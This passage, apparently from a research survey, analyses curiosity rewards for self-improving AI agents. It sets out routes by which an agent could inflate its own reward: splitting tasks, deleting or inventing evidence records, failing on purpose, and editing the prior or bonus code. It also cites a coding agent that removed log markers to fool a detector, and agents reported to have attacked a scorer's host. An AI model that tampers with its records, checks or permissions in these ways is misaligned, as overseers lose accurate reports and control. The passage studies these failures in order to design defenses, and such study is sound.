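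where the sum runs over all later observations. An observation earns a high reward if having it in the context makes later results easier to predict. This is a form of learning progress, and it needs no retraining.

The reward works best when each result depends only on the chosen action and some fixed unknown facts. Attempts at a list of tasks meet this condition as long as the agent's abilities don't change. In the Beta model, the first attempt at an untried task has an expected information gain of 0.193 nats. The expected reward is 0.057 with one later attempt and 0.155 with ten. The reward is lower than the information gain because the later attempts would have taught the agent part of the same thing anyway. The difference approaches zero as the number of later attempts grows.

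The method can fail when actions change the environment. Suppose an agent already knows that a server assigns each job to a random machine. Seeing which machine received a job helps the agent predict the next status report, so the observation earns a reward even though the agent has learned nothing new about how the server works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions can match expected information gain in every environment where outcomes are random and depend on the current state. A particular formula could still be a good approximation in a particular environment. But agents that edit their own skills can face this problem, because their edits change the results of their later attempts.

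The researchers tested the reward on an unknown mathematical function, the code-breaking game Mastermind and a game about how potions transform stones. When some observations were noisy, policies rewarded for raw prediction error did worse than random choice, while the new reward stayed effective. In the function test, it matched a policy trained directly on the final measure of success. These results show that in-context learning can supply a useful signal in simple settings, but not that a language model seeks information by itself, because they used small purpose-trained models and trained the policy with an explicit reward.

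### Beliefs supplied by the model

Other systems prompt a language model to state its beliefs, then reward the agent for testing or changing them. *WorldLLM* (2025) keeps a set of written hypotheses about how an environment responds to actions and revises them as results arrive. Amayuelas and colleagues consider it a working example of their four conditions and report that the agent received no outside reward. The agent did best when rewarded for prediction error. Rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate. That ranking might not hold in a noisy environment, given how prediction error performed in tests by Elmoznino and colleagues.

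*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to scientific data. Its system proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, writes a program to test it, and uses the findings to propose more hypotheses. To measure belief, the system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing the model the result. It counts the answers as successes and failures in the Beta model, adding the later answers to the earlier ones.

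The system calculates the Bayesian surprise from the beliefs before and after the test, but its search uses a simpler reward. The reward is 1 if the average belief in a hypothesis reaches or crosses 0.5 from one side, and 0 otherwise. The search favors branches with a high average reward and adds a count-based bonus for branches it has rarely visited.

This reward can miss large changes in belief. Suppose the model answers ten times before the test and ten times after it. If the number of "true" answers rises from 4 to 6, the belief moves from Beta(5, 7) to Beta(11, 11), its mean reaches 0.5, and the hypothesis earns the reward. If the number rises from 0 to 9, the final belief is Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45, and the hypothesis earns nothing. The old answers keep their full weight, so the formula gives the least credit for overturning the beliefs the model held most firmly.

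Agarwal and colleagues tested their system on 21 datasets, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. They report that, using GPT-4o, it found 5% to 29% more surprising results than other search methods. That comparison uses the same measure of surprise that the search rewards, so a study with human experts is a more independent check. The experts agreed that 67% of the discoveries the system counted as surprising were surprising.

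### Why stated confidence is a poor posterior

The width of a belief measured this way depends little on evidence. If 3 of the model's 10 answers are "true", its belief has a standard deviation of 0.13, which falls to 0.045 if 30 of 100 answers are "true". The agent has sampled the same model more often but learned nothing more about the hypothesis. The distribution describes how often the model gives a certain answer, so a variance bonus based on it would shrink with repeated sampling, even if nobody ran an experiment. Although Amayuelas and colleagues praise AutoDiscovery for testing its beliefs against data, their complaint about measuring the model's output also applies to this part of the method.

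The average can also be wrong. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large models are often poorly calibrated to the correct Bayesian predictions, citing 2025 work by Badola and colleagues on puzzles that take several turns to solve. (A model is calibrated if, for example, the statements it gives a 70% chance turn out to be true 70% of the time.) In the CDE experiments described earlier, ordinary GRPO training left a model about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence couldn't show where its knowledge was weak. This evidence is limited, and neither source measures how well an agent estimates its own success rate on tasks it might practice.

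A designer could still use the model's estimate of its own success rate as a weak prior and let verified attempts correct it. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on an untried task and then succeeds once in ten attempts. The estimate falls to 23% if the prior counts as two imaginary attempts, but only to 83% if it counts as a hundred. Even the two-attempt prior lowers the task's initial variance to 0.030, from 0.083 under a uniform prior. An overconfident model would therefore get a weaker curiosity signal for testing the estimates it is most confident about.

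## Can an agent inflate its own curiosity reward?

An agent can raise its curiosity reward without learning anything useful if it controls part of the calculation, such as the list of tasks, the stored results or the formula. Designers reward uncertainty because it often shows where the agent can learn, but the agent gets the reward whether or not it learns anything useful. How much it can gain this way depends partly on whether the reward is for being uncertain or for becoming less uncertain.

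### Two ways to pay for curiosity

If an agent receives a bonus equal to the drop in posterior variance after each attempt, and any rise is deducted, its total bonus always equals the starting variance minus the current variance. The total cannot exceed the starting variance, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, for an untried task with a uniform prior. If the bonus is instead the expected reduction, calculated before each attempt, the total can vary from run to run, but its average has the same limit.

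Sorg and colleagues instead reward the standard deviation itself on every visit. The standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the total reward grows roughly as √n, without limit. The table shows both totals for a task on which successes and failures alternate. The columns have different units, so only their growth can be compared.

| Attempts | Total paid for reducing variance | Total paid for standard deviation |
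| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.064 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.081 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.083 | 98 |

Expected information gain lies in between. Under a uniform prior, the average total is 0.85 nats over the first 10 attempts, 1.9 over 100 and 4.2 over 10,000, so it grows logarithmically.

An unlimited total isn't necessarily a problem, because each payment still fades. The last of the 10,000 attempts pays only 0.005, so an agent with anything better to do will leave. But this fading assumes a fixed list of tasks and a permanent record. Each new task brings another 1/12 of variance, and forgetting restores variance that the agent has already been paid to remove. There are five main ways to exploit this or to interfere with the calculation directly:

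| Route | Evidence that agents do it | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split one task into many entries | Argument only | Fixed task families |
| Lose or discount evidence | Argument only | Protected records |
| Make results noisy or leave them unrecorded | Shown for noise in games; argument only for missing records | External verifier that logs every attempt |
| Generate endless new tasks | Partly shown, through falling label accuracy | External verifier and payment for held-out improvement |
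| Edit the prior or the bonus | Argument only, though agents have tampered with other scores | Prior and bonus code that the agent can't change |

### More entries, less evidence

The scheduling task from earlier has 50 successes in 100 attempts and a variance of 0.0024. If the agent replaces it with ten narrower tasks, such as scheduling meetings on Mondays, and gives each an empty record, the total variance rises to 0.83, although the work is the same. If the agent instead divides the old results evenly among the new tasks, each has five successes in ten attempts, and the total variance is 0.19, still about 80 times the original.

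Splitting a record is sometimes right, as with the file-conversion task that mixed jobs the agent always completed with jobs it never did. A designer can allow for this by fixing broad task families and calculating the bonus from each family's combined record. The agent may still keep separate entries for planning, but they don't add to the bonus. However, the bonus then misses real differences within a family. GenericAgent's practice formula can be inflated in a similar way, since a newly invented category starts with the maximum score for breadth.

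Deleting evidence inflates the reward even faster than splitting it. If the agent erases a record after ten alternating results and the bonus doesn't subtract the variance this restores, the next ten attempts add another 0.064 of reward. Gradual forgetting restores variance more slowly. With the forgetting factor of 0.99 from Chong and colleagues' example, a balanced record eventually gains about 0.000025 of variance between results and loses it again with each new one. A bonus that ignored the gains would take about 3,300 results to give as much reward as an untried task, but it would continue indefinitely.

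An agent that edits its own code could also trigger forgetting with a trivial change. In the earlier three-task example, halving the weight of old evidence after an edit to shared code doubled the total variance from 0.023 to 0.046. If renaming a variable also halves that weight, the agent could inflate its curiosity reward by renaming variables repeatedly.

Penalizing the agent for every rise in variance would remove this incentive, but it would also discourage the agent from reporting that its old results no longer applied. An agent that had really improved its code would lose 0.023 for reporting this. It is safer to let the verifier control the record and set the discount using the paired tests described earlier.

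### Results that never settle

If an attempt leaves no record, the task stays as uncertain as before. An untried task has a posterior standard deviation of 0.289, so under a standard-deviation bonus, 100 unrecorded attempts would earn 28.9, compared with 8.5 for the recorded attempts in the table. This can happen without deception, since a task that always crashes the logging software would look untried forever. A bonus for actual reductions in variance would be zero here, but a bonus for the expected reduction would stay positive on every attempt. The verifier can prevent this by opening an entry before each attempt and counting a missing result as a failure.

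An agent can also keep its results unpredictable by failing on purpose. After 95 successes in 100 attempts, the posterior variance is 0.0005. If the agent deliberately fails half the time, the variance is 0.0024, more than four times as high. MoPPS and BOTS would also keep selecting the task, because they target a success rate of 0.5. An external verifier can't fix this, since the failures are real, but rewarding the agent for reducing variance at least limits the total bonus it can earn.

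Some agents in the video games described earlier learned to produce noise when an action allowed it. They kept calling up random photographs, which earned them a curiosity reward. This is weaker evidence that language-model agents would fail deliberately, because they would have to connect their own mistakes with a higher bonus.

### Task generators rewarded for uncertainty

The best evidence about inflated curiosity in language models comes from systems that write their own practice tasks. In *R-Zero* (2025), a Challenger model writes questions and a Solver model answers each one several times. The Challenger's reward is

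1 − 2|p − ½|,

where p is the share of answers that match the Solver's most common answer. If five of ten answers agree, the reward is 1. If nine agree, it is 0.2, and if all ten agree, it is 0. The Solver then trains on a filtered set of these questions, using its own most common answers as the correct ones. The two models take turns training.

This reward measures uncertainty about outcomes, not posterior variance. If the Solver answered the same question 1,000 times and half the answers agreed, the posterior standard deviation of the agreement rate would be only 0.016, but the Challenger would still receive the full reward.

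The Solver's answers can also agree without being correct. A question with a missing number has no right answer, but it earns the full reward if half the Solver's answers happen to match. The Solver would then learn to give the matching answer.

The method produced useful learning at first. One model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests over three rounds. But VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of the Solver's chosen answers, as judged by a stronger language model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. It also reports that Huang, who co-wrote the R-Zero paper, acknowledged a fundamental problem for this kind of self-improvement. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) reports that performance also declined after the third round.

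These figures show that a reward for the Solver's uncertainty can't keep the training data accurate. They don't prove that the Challenger learned to write bad questions, because harder questions would also lead to more wrong answers, even if every question were sound.

### Disagreement between several solvers

Selvendran and Zhang tried to improve the signal by comparing answers from three solvers. Two were the same trained model with different amounts of randomness in its answers, and the third was a smaller model from another family. Each answered ten times and submitted its most common answer. The disagreement score was 0 if all three matched, about 0.58 if two matched, and 1 if all differed. The Challenger received an uncertainty reward like R-Zero's plus half the disagreement score, minus a penalty for repetitive wording.

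This is closer to the ensembles used to estimate posterior variance. It can detect a question that one model gets confidently wrong, provided another model disagrees. But it would also give the maximum score to an ambiguous question that each solver interpreted differently.

The Solver trained on the new questions averaged 45.7% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 44.4% for the R-Zero Solver. On easier word problems it scored 0.6 points lower. However, the new method included an extra round of Challenger training, and the R-Zero baseline came from the first round, so the additional training could explain some of the gain. Selvendran and Zhang give no error bars.

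During Challenger training, the average disagreement score rose from 0.61 to 0.72 over eight batches. The paper interprets this as a sign of a richer training signal, but a Challenger that had learned to write confusing questions would produce the same increase. Distinguishing these explanations would have required measuring how many questions had clear answers and how many of the Solver's labels were right. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test whether the method avoids R-Zero's decline over several rounds.

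### Correct answers to useless questions

A more reliable check is to run code, because a popular wrong answer can't become the label when a program's actual output provides the answer. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that proposes coding tasks, receives a reward for choosing ones it can learn from, and then solves them. *LongZero* (2026) contrasts its use of code execution for verification with R-Zero's reliance on a Challenger and Solver that develop together.

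But running the code doesn't show whether the task was worth doing. A generator could write arithmetic programs forever, each one new, correctly checked and hard enough that the solver only sometimes succeeds. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a related criticism of R-Zero's reward when it is applied to models that use image tools. The reward measures how uncertain the solver is, but not whether a question needs a tool or would teach the solver to use tools better.

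A penalty for repetition helps only a little, because questions with different wording can still exercise the same skill. In Selvendran and Zhang's experiment, the penalty was based on similarity of wording and averaged at most 0.004, so the questions rarely repeated each other's text. *Dr. Zero* (2026) argues that existing self-training methods often do poorly on open-ended search questions because they lack diverse data and access to tools. Its generator is designed to produce challenging, verifiable queries.

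Another option is to ask a language model which new tasks are interesting. Molinaro and colleagues note that some systems already do this, assuming that models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting. They tested that assumption by directly comparing how models and people choose goals, which they say researchers hadn't done before. Most models chose very differently from people, so a model's approval is weak evidence that a task is useful.

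The problem is older than language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

### Changing the prior or the formula

An agent that can edit its curiosity software can inflate its reward without new tasks or missing evidence. If it replaces the uniform prior with Beta(0.1, 0.1), the variance of every untried task rises from 0.083 to 0.208. One attempt removes most of that variance (a failure reduces it to 0.035), but the next untried task starts at 0.208 again. An even simpler method is to multiply the curiosity coefficient by ten, which multiplies every curiosity reward by ten.

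In the closest practical case, which didn't involve a curiosity reward, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its coding agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the detector relied on. This shows that a search over code edits can find a way around a measurement, but not that an agent would do the same to earn a curiosity bonus.

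The remedy is to store the prior, the coefficient and the code for the bonus where the agent can't change them. The agent may still be able to manipulate the inputs, so the record that supplies them also needs protection.

### The delusion box

One theoretical argument is that a curious agent has less reason to cheat than other agents. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. Each agent can use a "delusion box" to replace its observations before it receives them.

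A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward. If it expects to earn 0.5 per step without the box and the maximum is 1, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds certain that the box exists. An agent that seeks a particular observed goal can make the box show that goal, and an agent that seeks correct predictions can make it show something predictable.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its score is minus the total prior probability of the environments still consistent with its history. Suppose there are eight equally likely environments and half of them contain a delusion box. Using the box can prove that it exists, which leaves four environments and a score of −0.5. Exploring the real environment can narrow the possibilities to one, for a score of −0.125, so the agent has a reason to stop using the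 box.

An agent can't create new knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows what it is putting there. Orseau gives this intuition in Muehlhauser's 2013 interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't claim to prove it. Their argument strictly applies to an agent that already knows which environment it is in, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They note that the proofs a Gödel machine requires wouldn't prevent an agent from using the box. If the agent's goal is to maximize a number that the box can raise, a proof that the box raises it would count in favor of using the box.

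The argument is also limited because the 2011 agent works only in environments without randomness, as Orseau acknowledges in the interview. In a random environment, each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the agent's history, so the agent's score improves even though it learns nothing about the coin. Orseau says that staring at random noise forever could count as self-delusion.

### Knowledge-seeking in random worlds

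Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, correct this with an agent that seeks information about which environment it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes this aim from entropy-seeking. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it considers unlikely, while an information-seeking agent maximizes expected information gain, so it has no reason to keep tossing a coin it knows to be fair. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the two aims coincide when all the possible environments are deterministic, so the problem doesn't arise in that case.

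Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. These are strong results for an ideal agent, and they support rewarding information gain instead of unpredictability. They don't solve the problem of useless tasks, though, because the agent values knowledge about every part of its environment equally, whether or not anyone needs it.

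### When the agent can edit its record

The ideal agents above have accurate memories. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, consider an environment that can rewrite an agent's memory. The agent can sometimes detect a change by checking whether it would have taken the recorded actions. But the environment can avoid detection by repeatedly letting the agent act for ten steps, deleting the last five from memory, and changing the final observation that remains. After 1,000 steps, the environment has changed the memory about 100 times and left about 500 entries, yet every recorded action is one the agent would have taken. The same method works on a knowledge-seeking agent.

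A reliable clock shows how many entries there should be, which helps the knowledge-seeker more than the other agents. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could still deceive reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents indefinitely, because their behavior can become predictable. The knowledge-seeker's actions stay hard to predict, so the environment could make only a limited number of changes without creating an inconsistency. They caution that their argument is incomplete, since the environment might be able to turn a real history into a false one without predicting each action.

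In a self-improvement loop, the agent may be able to change the record, a case neither paper covers. The 2011 result depends on a score calculated from what the agent observed. If the score comes from a stored file instead, an agent that can edit the file could delete evidence to raise a bonus for being uncertain, or invent evidence to raise a bonus for becoming more certain. For example, adding 1,000 invented successes to an empty record cuts the variance to about 0.000001 and earns the agent almost the full 0.083 without a single attempt.

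Orseau's argument that an agent can't fake knowledge also assumes that the agent remembers what it did. A language-model agent often loses its working context between tasks. If it invents results in one session and reads them from a file in a later one, it can't tell them from real evidence. The theory therefore gives little assurance about an agent whose record can be edited. An append-only log that only the verifier can write to would restore the theory's assumption.

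*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* supports a different defense, calculating an agent's reward from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. The agent would then gain nothing from altering its record if it understood that the altered record was false. But the method needs an accurate model, and a curious agent is meant to spend its time where its model is inaccurate.

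### Paying for verified improvement

A designer can also limit curiosity to choosing tasks, and reward the agent for better results on separate tasks that it can't see or edit. Useless practice then earns no reward, however uncertain its outcome. An early version of this idea is Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which Ren and colleagues describe as undoing changes to an agent's behavior unless they lead to a lasting acceleration in reward. This prevents inflation only if the reward excludes the curiosity bonus. Otherwise, an edit that doubled the bonus would count as a success.

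The test tasks must also stay the same from one version to the next. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* criticizes the Huxley-Gödel Machine for testing agents on randomly drawn tasks, because an agent can score well by getting easy ones. Its system, SIFT, uses a fixed set of 50 programming tasks during the search and saves the full benchmark of 225 for the end. In one run, the score on the fixed set rose from 16% to 38%. The improvement on the full benchmark was about half as large, from 20.0% for the starting agent to 31.1% for the final one.

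Rewarding an agent for improvement gives it an incentive to do badly at first. An agent that deliberately fails the initial test and then performs normally appears to have learned a great deal. The designer can reduce this problem by measuring the starting score before the agent has any reason to lower it, and rewarding only gains over the best score so far. The total reward then can't exceed the gap between the starting score and 100%, and an agent that gets worse and then recovers gets no reward for the recovery.

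Repeated testing can still reward luck, as trying many edits can. If an agent's true success rate stays at 50% and each test has 100 independent attempts, the best result from 50 tests will be about 61% on average. The designer can avoid rewarding most of those 11 extra points by requiring a second test on new tasks before giving each reward.

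## When is it dangerous to send an agent where it knows least?

A curiosity signal can lead to harm even when the agent doesn't game it and every number is correct. An agent may have little evidence about a task because the task rarely comes up, because each attempt is expensive or can't be undone, or because people have deliberately kept the agent away from it. The reason doesn't affect the posterior variance, because the Beta record contains only successes and failures.

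Suppose an agent helps run a small company's server, and the administrators have never let it delete old backups.

| Task | Record | Reason for the amount of evidence | Posterior variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting old backups | untried | Administrators withheld it | 0.083 |
| Annual tax return | 1 of 2 | Comes up once a year | 0.050 |
| Email | 8 of 10 | Fairly new task | 0.014 |
| Scheduling | 50 of 100 | Comes up every day | 0.0024 |

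An agent that follows posterior variance would try to delete the backups first. Expected information gain ranks the tasks in the same order. If the administrators refuse and the evidence record stays empty, the task stays at the top of the list. Counting each refusal as a failure would move it below the tax return after two refusals, but the record would wrongly count as evidence that the agent is bad at deleting backups. Permission therefore needs an entry separate from the evidence record.

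A success rate doesn't measure harm. If the verifier checks only that files were deleted, it will count deleting a company's last good backup as a success.

An agent may take an action it knows will be penalized if the bonus is large enough. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes this in a simulation with four doors, each open with probability 0.5. The agent could check the doors with a noisy sensor or crash into one, which carried a larger penalty but showed for certain whether that door was open. The researchers added a bonus for the expected change in the agent's belief, a measure related to information gain. Crashing into a door the agent is completely unsure about changes this measure of belief by 1, so with a coefficient of 100 it earns a bonus of 100 points. With that coefficient, the agent crashed more often because the bonus outweighed the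 penalty. Without the bonus, it usually drove up to the doors, sensed once or twice and went through an open one. The paper doesn't report how many crashes the bonus caused. In Hunt the Wumpus, the cave game described earlier, the same kind of mistake would kill the agent.

### Why trying everything ends in disaster

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that asymptotic optimality, a standard goal for learning agents, leads to disaster in worlds with traps. An agent meets the strong version if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. The weak version requires this only on average over time. Like the MDP guarantees discussed earlier, this standard doesn't penalize an agent for having fallen into a trap.

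Strong asymptotic optimality requires a great deal of exploration. Suppose an agent tries something a hundred times and then stops. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the next try would bring maximum reward forever. If the agent never makes that try, it falls far short of the best possible result in that environment. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to try every computable course of action infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximum reward forever.

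Suppose a course of action has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent's chance of surviving is at most 37% over a thousand tries, at most 0.005% over ten thousand, and zero over infinitely many. The agent can avoid destruction only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of opportunity incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it became unable to harm itself. The same argument applies to any other event the agent could cause.

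The theorem covers one agent that uses Thompson sampling and two that explore for expected information gain. It applies because of the guarantee these agents meet, not because of a particular curiosity signal. An agent whose variance bonus fades may not keep trying everything, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to it.

A Bayes-optimal agent can also stop exploring. In one example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% prior chance that it never starts giving rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start and then returning to the safe action unless it gives a reward is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another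 try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop. Settling on one option, which looked like a weakness earlier, can keep the agent alive in a dangerous world.

The theorem gives no time by which disaster must happen. If designers retire an agent after it has tried an action with a 0.1% risk 20 times, the chance of disaster is about 2%. They can also restore some systems from a copy after a mistake, though most of the agent's real environment can't be restored this way. If they permanently remove the agent's permission to delete backups, deleting them becomes inaccessible, which satisfies the theorem without a disaster and without losing anything the company wanted. The theorem is a strong reason not to demand asymptotic optimality from an agent in a dangerous environment, but it doesn't predict what a supervised agent with a finite lifetime will do.

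### Subtracting uncertainty

The quantity that attracts a curious agent to what it doesn't know can also be used to keep an agent away from it. This is common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of past data and can't collect more. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism is counterproductive there, because the agent confidently chooses actions that the data barely cover and then fails when deployed. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), Jin, Yang and Wang reverse the sign of the bonus in a standard exploration method.

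The table shows how this changes the ranking of the four server tasks.

| Task | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Mean − 2 standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting old backups | 1.08 | −0.08 |
| Email | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Annual tax return | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Scheduling | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Deleting backups drops from first place to last. But the tax return also ranks low, even though practicing it on a test copy would be harmless and useful. Pessimism is a serious drawback in an agent meant to improve, because the agent may never try a good option and so never collect the evidence that it is good.

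Reversing the sign still measures uncertainty about success, not about harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the posterior to harm directly. The system considers several theories of how the world works, each with a posterior probability and a prediction of how likely an action is to cause harm. It multiplies these two numbers for each theory, takes the largest product and divides it by

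δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is never below the true probability of harm. This holds because the posterior probability of the true theory is unlikely ever to fall below δ times its prior.

Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 99% and predicts a 0.01% chance of harm, while another has a posterior probability of 1% and predicts a 50% chance. The average prediction is about 0.5%. With δ = 0.1 and a prior of 0.5 for the true theory, the bound is 10%. The system could block the action or ask a person whenever the bound exceeds a set limit. But nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory, and the guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the list.

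### Asking a mentor

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar needs another source of new experience. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or a program that people already trust. Mentee uses curiosity to decide when to hand over control, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor choose what to do.

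Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as its mentor and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. The reasoning is that Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn.

Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor and all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The test favors Mentee because only its mentor knew the trap locations, but it shows that even an unskilled mentor can help if it avoids danger. Mentee can still cause a disaster when it acts on its own,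 because it may wrongly expect an unfamiliar action to be safe.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this danger with a pessimistic agent. The agent keeps a posterior over models of the world and considers the most probable ones that together cover a chosen share of it, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. This method uses the whole posterior instead of its variance, but the agent still has to consider more models when it is less certain.

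For example, suppose the agent gives 90% probability to a model in which the old backups are useless and 7% to a model in which they are the only copies of some files. Deleting them is worth 0.9 if they are useless and 0 if they are the only copies. Archiving them is worth 0.6 either way. At 85% pessimism, the agent considers only the first model, so it deletes the backups. At 95%, it considers both models. Deleting then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent archives the backups.

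The agent decides whether to ask its mentor by drawing one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling. It asks the mentor when the sampled mentor would do better in the sampled world than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever its best worst-case value is zero.

Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks less and less often. It also has a safety guarantee. For any event that has never happened, the chance that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

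1 − (1 − b)/w,

where b is the share of the posterior that the agent considers. To define w, imagine a world identical to the real one except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Then w is the agent's prior probability for that world. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds. If the agent considers enough models to include the one where reward stops, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks its mentor.

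The agent avoids new events because any of them might end all reward. This argument mirrors the proof about asymptotic optimality, in which the agent has to keep trying things because one more try might bring maximum reward forever. Designers don't have to describe the events they fear, but each event must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent.

The guarantee can require extreme caution. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires b to be at least 99.999999%. Computing the plan is intractable except with very simple models, and Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The agent is also reluctant to cause good events that have never happened. The guarantee no longer covers a bad event once the mentor has caused it.

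### How much help an agent needs

A person can't supervise every step, so how often an agent asks for help matters. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the regret of the paper's algorithm and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero.

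*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for environments where actions have permanent effects. Its agent also applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Both the agent's regret and its number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps. If requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, an agent might ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million. These results depend on how well the agent judges similarity, because advice about one file system may be wrong for another that looks the same.

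### Expanding a safe set

Safe Bayesian optimization lets an agent explore without a mentor at each step if it starts with some options known to be safe. The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It uses Gaussian processes to estimate how well each option performs and whether it meets the safety limits. SafeOpt treats an option as safe only if even the low end of its estimated safety range is acceptable.

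*Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) describes two groups of safe options that SafeOpt may test. A "maximiser" might be the best safe option, and testing an "expander" might show that more options are safe. The standard version tests whichever option in these groups has the widest confidence interval. It therefore uses posterior uncertainty as a curiosity signal, but only within the safe set.

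Suppose a robot arm is safe if its stopping margin is above zero, and the agent may test a speed only if the lower bound on that margin, the estimate minus two standard deviations, is also above zero. At a moderate speed, the estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the lower bound is 0.3 and the agent may test that speed. At a higher speed, the estimate is 0.6 but the standard deviation is 0.4, so the lower bound is −0.2 and the agent may not test it. If tests at the moderate speed reduce the standard deviation at the higher speed to 0.2 without changing the estimate, the lower bound rises to 0.2 and the agent may test the higher speed too.

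*GoSafe* (2021) explains that SafeOpt can find the best option connected to the initial safe set, to a chosen precision, while staying safe with high probability. It may miss a better option on the other side of an unsafe region. The guarantee also assumes that the Gaussian process describes the system correctly. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that SafeOpt's strong guarantees apply when decisions don't change the state of the environment. An agent that edits its own code violates this condition.

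### Exploring inside a permitted set

A designer can combine these methods for a self-improving agent:

1. People list the tasks that the agent may attempt freely, because mistakes are cheap and reversible.
2. Within that list, the agent practices the task with the largest posterior variance.
3. For any other task, the agent gets no curiosity bonus and must ask before making an attempt.
4. Results from approved attempts go into the record, but only people can add a task to the list.

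In the server example, people could permit email, scheduling and tax returns on a test copy. The agent would practice the tax return. It could propose deleting old backups, but approval for one attempt wouldn't cover any others. People would also have to protect the list of permitted tasks from the agent, as with the evidence record.

Within the permitted set, the agent can still ask for help when it is unsure, but posterior variance alone is a poor trigger. Suppose the agent starts from a uniform prior and asks for help until the posterior standard deviation of its success rate falls below 0.1. It will stop asking after seven straight successes, but also after seven straight failures. A better trigger is the posterior mean minus two standard deviations, which is 0.69 after the seven successes and −0.09 after the seven failures. If the agent asks for help whenever this value is below 0.5,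 it will ask after the failures but not after the successes.

These rules limit the effects of a curiosity bonus, but an agent may have other reasons to leave the permitted set. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed driven mainly by a wish to understand how their scorer worked. This doesn't show that a curiosity bonus was involved, because an agent can also seek information to get a better score. Access controls therefore have to work even if the agent has no curiosity bonus.

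### Letting people do the testing

A ranking that would be dangerous for an agent to follow can be useful to human evaluators. If deleting backups is at the top, they can test the agent on that task on a disposable copy of the server before deployment, or skip the test and keep the task off limits.

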